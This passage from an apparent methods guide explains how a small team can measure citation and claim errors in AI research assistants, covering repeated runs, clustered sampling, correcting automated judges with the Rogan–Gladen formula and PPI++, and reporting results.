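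The questions should come from people who use such tools, perhaps through a library's enquiry desk. Usage data can help the team divide the questions among subjects. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) lists the subjects that Asta, Ai2's research assistant, assigned to its users' queries. Asta labelled about 301,000 queries as medicine alone, 113,000 as computer science and 66,000 as psychology. A test with only computer science questions, which AI researchers can write most easily, would miss most of what these users ask.

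Some questions should cover recent and disputed topics, where earlier tests found more invented references and one-sided answers. If the team chooses, for example, 30 ordinary questions, 10 recent ones and 10 disputed ones, it should report the three groups separately, because a single average would depend on how many questions of each kind the team happened to choose.

The team should fix the prompt, model version and search setting before asking any questions, and record the date of each answer. Some products don't reveal all of these details. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the same chatbot name can refer to different models over time. Bernstein and colleagues couldn't see which exact version of ChatGPT-5 had answered their orthopaedic questions. They also asked all the questions about each guideline in one conversation,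 as many as 29 at a time, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Starting a new conversation for each question, with the product's memory switched off, avoids this problem.

Some interfaces let the user lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to get steadier results, because this also changes the model's behaviour.

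The team should save the text of every cited page on the day the agent answers. Pages change and disappear, and without a copy nobody can tell whether the agent misread a page or the publisher edited it later.

### Repeated runs

The same question can produce a very different list of references the next time someone asks it. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They compared every pair of reports using Jaccard similarity:

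J = items found in both reports / items found in either report

The median overlap in cited web addresses was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports shared only about two. The names that the reports mentioned, such as companies and hacking groups, overlapped more (0.12). These results come from one prompt to one agent. The evidence may have been more stable than the addresses, because different addresses can lead to the same article or to articles that support the same claim.

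Asta, which searches a database of papers, was more consistent. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked it ten questions about the study of science and repeated them four days later. For one question, 21 of the 22 original references reappeared, but for another only 13 of 38 did. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of references was 0.78 for the former question and 0.24 for the latter.

Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, published a protocol for measuring this drift. They tested four widely available tools in two ways. In one, the tool answered an ordinary request for literature. In the other, it wrote a Boolean query (a search string with operators such as AND and OR), which they ran in the Scopus database. They examined up to 20 records from each of 16 runs, checked whether each DOI worked and whether the details were right, and compared the records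 with a librarian's list and with those from repeated runs.

Ordinary requests often returned too few records, and these overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries produced more records that the researchers could verify, but the results still varied between runs. Even a list of entirely correct references can therefore be a poor basis for a review that someone else needs to reproduce. Aaron Tay argues in *Better AI Search Rubrics* that repeatability is crucial for a systematic review but may matter much less to an undergraduate writing an essay on a familiar topic.

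Scores vary between runs too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), one coding agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the same tasks in each of ten identical runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point improvement on those tasks takes about 9 runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

A small team can't afford 36 runs, and new questions are a better use of its money than repeats when it wants to estimate an average error rate. In an example Miller works through, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, while asking twice as many different questions would halve it. The team could ask each of its 50 questions once to estimate the error rate, then ask ten of them four more times to measure drift.

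### Choosing and checking claims

A long report may contain more than a hundred claims, and some matter far more than others. Huang and colleagues rated the importance of claims in their *DeepFact* test from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the report's argument fails without it). Their example sample takes 40% of its claims from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2.

Checking a larger share of the central claims than of the minor ones focuses the checkers' time on the claims that matter, but it distorts the overall error rate unless the team corrects for it. Suppose a report has 20 central claims and 80 minor ones, and the team checks 10 of each and finds that 4 of the central claims and 1 of the minor ones lack support. The raw error rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Weighting each group by its share of the report gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. The team should publish both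 the 16% and the 40% for central claims, which will probably matter more to readers.

Before the checking starts, someone should put all the answers in the same format and remove the names of the systems that wrote them. People who label claims should not see the automated judge's verdict first, since it can sway them.

The team should also plant errors among the claims. Huang and colleagues based theirs on mistakes that research agents had made, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. Planting an error takes little work because the person who alters a claim only has to confirm that the new version is wrong. A few dozen planted errors give only a rough estimate of a checker's detection rate. If a checker catches 34 out of 40, its true rate could plausibly be between 71% and 93%. The team must exclude the planted errors when calculating the agent's own error rate.

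### Why 1,000 claims are worth fewer

Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together because they share a topic, a search and a set of sources. The within-answer correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if the claims are independent, and 1 if every claim in an answer is right or every one is wrong. Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey several patients from each clinic. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual formula:

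design effect = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × within-answer correlation

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. With 50 answers, 20 claims from each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 1,000 claims are then worth about 345. If 20% of them lack support, the 95% margin of error is

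1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 345) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points

A calculation that treated all 1,000 claims as independent would give 2.5 points.

Checking more claims from the same answers helps only a little. At this correlation, 50 answers can never give more precision than 500 independent claims, however many claims the team checks. Checking ten claims from each of 100 answers, still 1,000 in total, would reduce the margin to 3.4 points. Collecting more answers and checking fewer claims in each is usually better, unless the checkers need a long time to learn each new topic.

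The orthopaedic study shows how strongly errors can cluster within answers. ChatGPT-5 got all the details right in 49.34% of its references, and the median answer had eight references. If the errors were independent, an answer with eight references would have a 0.35% chance (0.4934⁸) of being error-free. Some answers had fewer references, which probably raises the expected share of error-free answers to about 1%, or three or four of the 350. The actual number was 28 (8%). None of these was among the 45 answers about hip dysplasia in children, so the errors may also have clustered by topic.

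In a standard model of clustered counts, a within-answer correlation of roughly 0.25 would produce the 8%. These were errors in bibliographic details, and errors in claims may cluster less. But if the correlation in the team's test were also 0.25, its 1,000 claims would provide only as much information as 174 independent claims, and the margin of error would be about 6 points.

The team doesn't have to guess the correlation. It can use a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows:

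1. Draw 50 answers at random from the 50 collected, allowing the same answer to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the error rate for that draw, using all the checked claims in each answer.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Huang and colleagues did this with the 15 reports in their test set. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, beat GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points, with an interval from 7.4 to 23.3. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain. Miller found that allowing for clustering can triple the standard error. His example is a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations for a team without a statistician.

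To compare two systems, the team should ask both the same questions and analyse the difference in their scores on each one. If each system's error rate has a margin of 4.2 points, the difference between the two rates has a margin of 5.9 points when the scores are unrelated. That margin falls to 4.2 points when the systems tend to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores.

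### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose the automated judge flags 30% of the claims as unsupported. To interpret that figure, the team needs to know the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity, the share of supported claims that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

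true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge catches 85% of bad claims and passes 90% of good ones, the estimate is

(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%

An example with 1,000 claims confirms the result. If 267 of them lack support, the judge correctly flags 227 of those and wrongly flags 73 of the other 733, for a total of 300 flagged claims.

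The correction matters most for very good systems. If only 2% of an agent's claims lacked support, this judge would still flag 11.5%, most of them wrongly. If the true rate were above 40%, the judge would understate it instead.

The team also has to estimate the judge's accuracy from claims that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people have labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims. With 345 effective claims in the test, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 9 points, so the true rate could be from 18% to 36%. Even an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margin only to about 6 points, because the judge's accuracy would still be estimated from 200 labels.

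A team that can label only 200 claims may therefore do better without the judge. If people checked four random claims from each of the 50 answers, the margin would be about 7 points at a correlation of 0.1. This assumes people label the claims correctly, which the team can test with the planted errors.

Measuring a judge's accuracy once and reusing the figures for many systems saves work, but it can produce wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler had automated judges grade two models' answers to biology questions, and the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. When Fiedler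 used one set of accuracy figures for both models, a corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with apparent confidence.

Fiedler's simulations favour another method, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust the estimate. Suppose people find that 25% of the claims in a random sample lack support, and the judge flags 28% of that sample but 30% of all claims. The sample is probably slightly better supported than the full set, so the method raises the 25% by some part of the two-point difference. The estimate remained fairly stable in the simulations even when the judge was poor, but the method needs human labels for every system.

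The choice between the methods also depends on how the team got its labelled claims. Lee and colleagues show that if the labelled set has a different proportion of bad claims from the test, as it will with many planted errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased but PPI++ can become biased. However, the Rogan–Gladen estimate assumes that the judge catches real errors as often as planted ones, and it will understate the error rate if planted errors are easier to spot. The safest approach is to label a random sample of the agent's real claims and use planted errors mainly to test the labellers.

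If a judge flags nothing, no formula can correct its result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on agents that handle transactions, points out that the true error rate could then be anything until people label some cases themselves.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a useful model for a team that needs to correct for both clustering and an AI judge's errors. Its researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the review comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar, and measured its accuracy on 164 labelled pairs. They then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula inside a bootstrap that resampled whole papers, so the intervals accounted for both.

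### Reporting the result

Each of the six questions about a referenced claim needs its own result, because a system can do well on one and badly on another. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their figure of 49.34% is an upper bound on the share of reliable references, because they checked only bibliographic details.

The results also need different denominators. Existence and correct details are measured as shares of references, topic and support as shares of claim-source pairs, and truth as a share of claims. Balance is judged once per answer, so its sample size is 50 no matter how many claims the team checks. If 10 of the 50 answers are one-sided, the rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, so that margin is approximate.

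Finally, the team should publish every label with the reason for it, along with the prompts, answers and saved pages where copyright allows. Readers can then challenge a label they think is wrong instead of trusting or rejecting the whole study. Huang and colleagues release each claim with its report, verdict and reasons, and they number the versions of the benchmark so that each score refers to a particular set of labels.

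### Questions to ask of a published error rate

- What counted as an error, and is the rate a share of references, claims or answers?
- Which model and search setting did the researchers test, and when?
- Did the questions come from real users, or did the researchers write them to be difficult or misleading?
- How many separate answers does the rate come from, and does the margin of error allow for clustering?
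- How often did the judge, human or automated, miss known errors or reject sound claims?
- What did the researchers do with sources they couldn't open and requests the system declined?
- Did they build one of the systems in the comparison?
- Can anyone else inspect the labels?

### Checking a single answer

A reader usually has time to check only a few claims. If 20% of the claims in a report lack support, five chosen at random will all pass about a third of the time. It is better to start with the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong:

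1. Open its reference and compare the title with the one in the answer.
2. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Compare the people or conditions studied, the numbers and the degree of certainty.
3. Check the publisher's page for a retraction notice.
4. Search separately for a recent review of the question, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.
5. If the decision is important, ask again in a new conversation. A different conclusion is a reason for doubt, but the same conclusion is only weak reassurance, since a model can repeat its mistakes.
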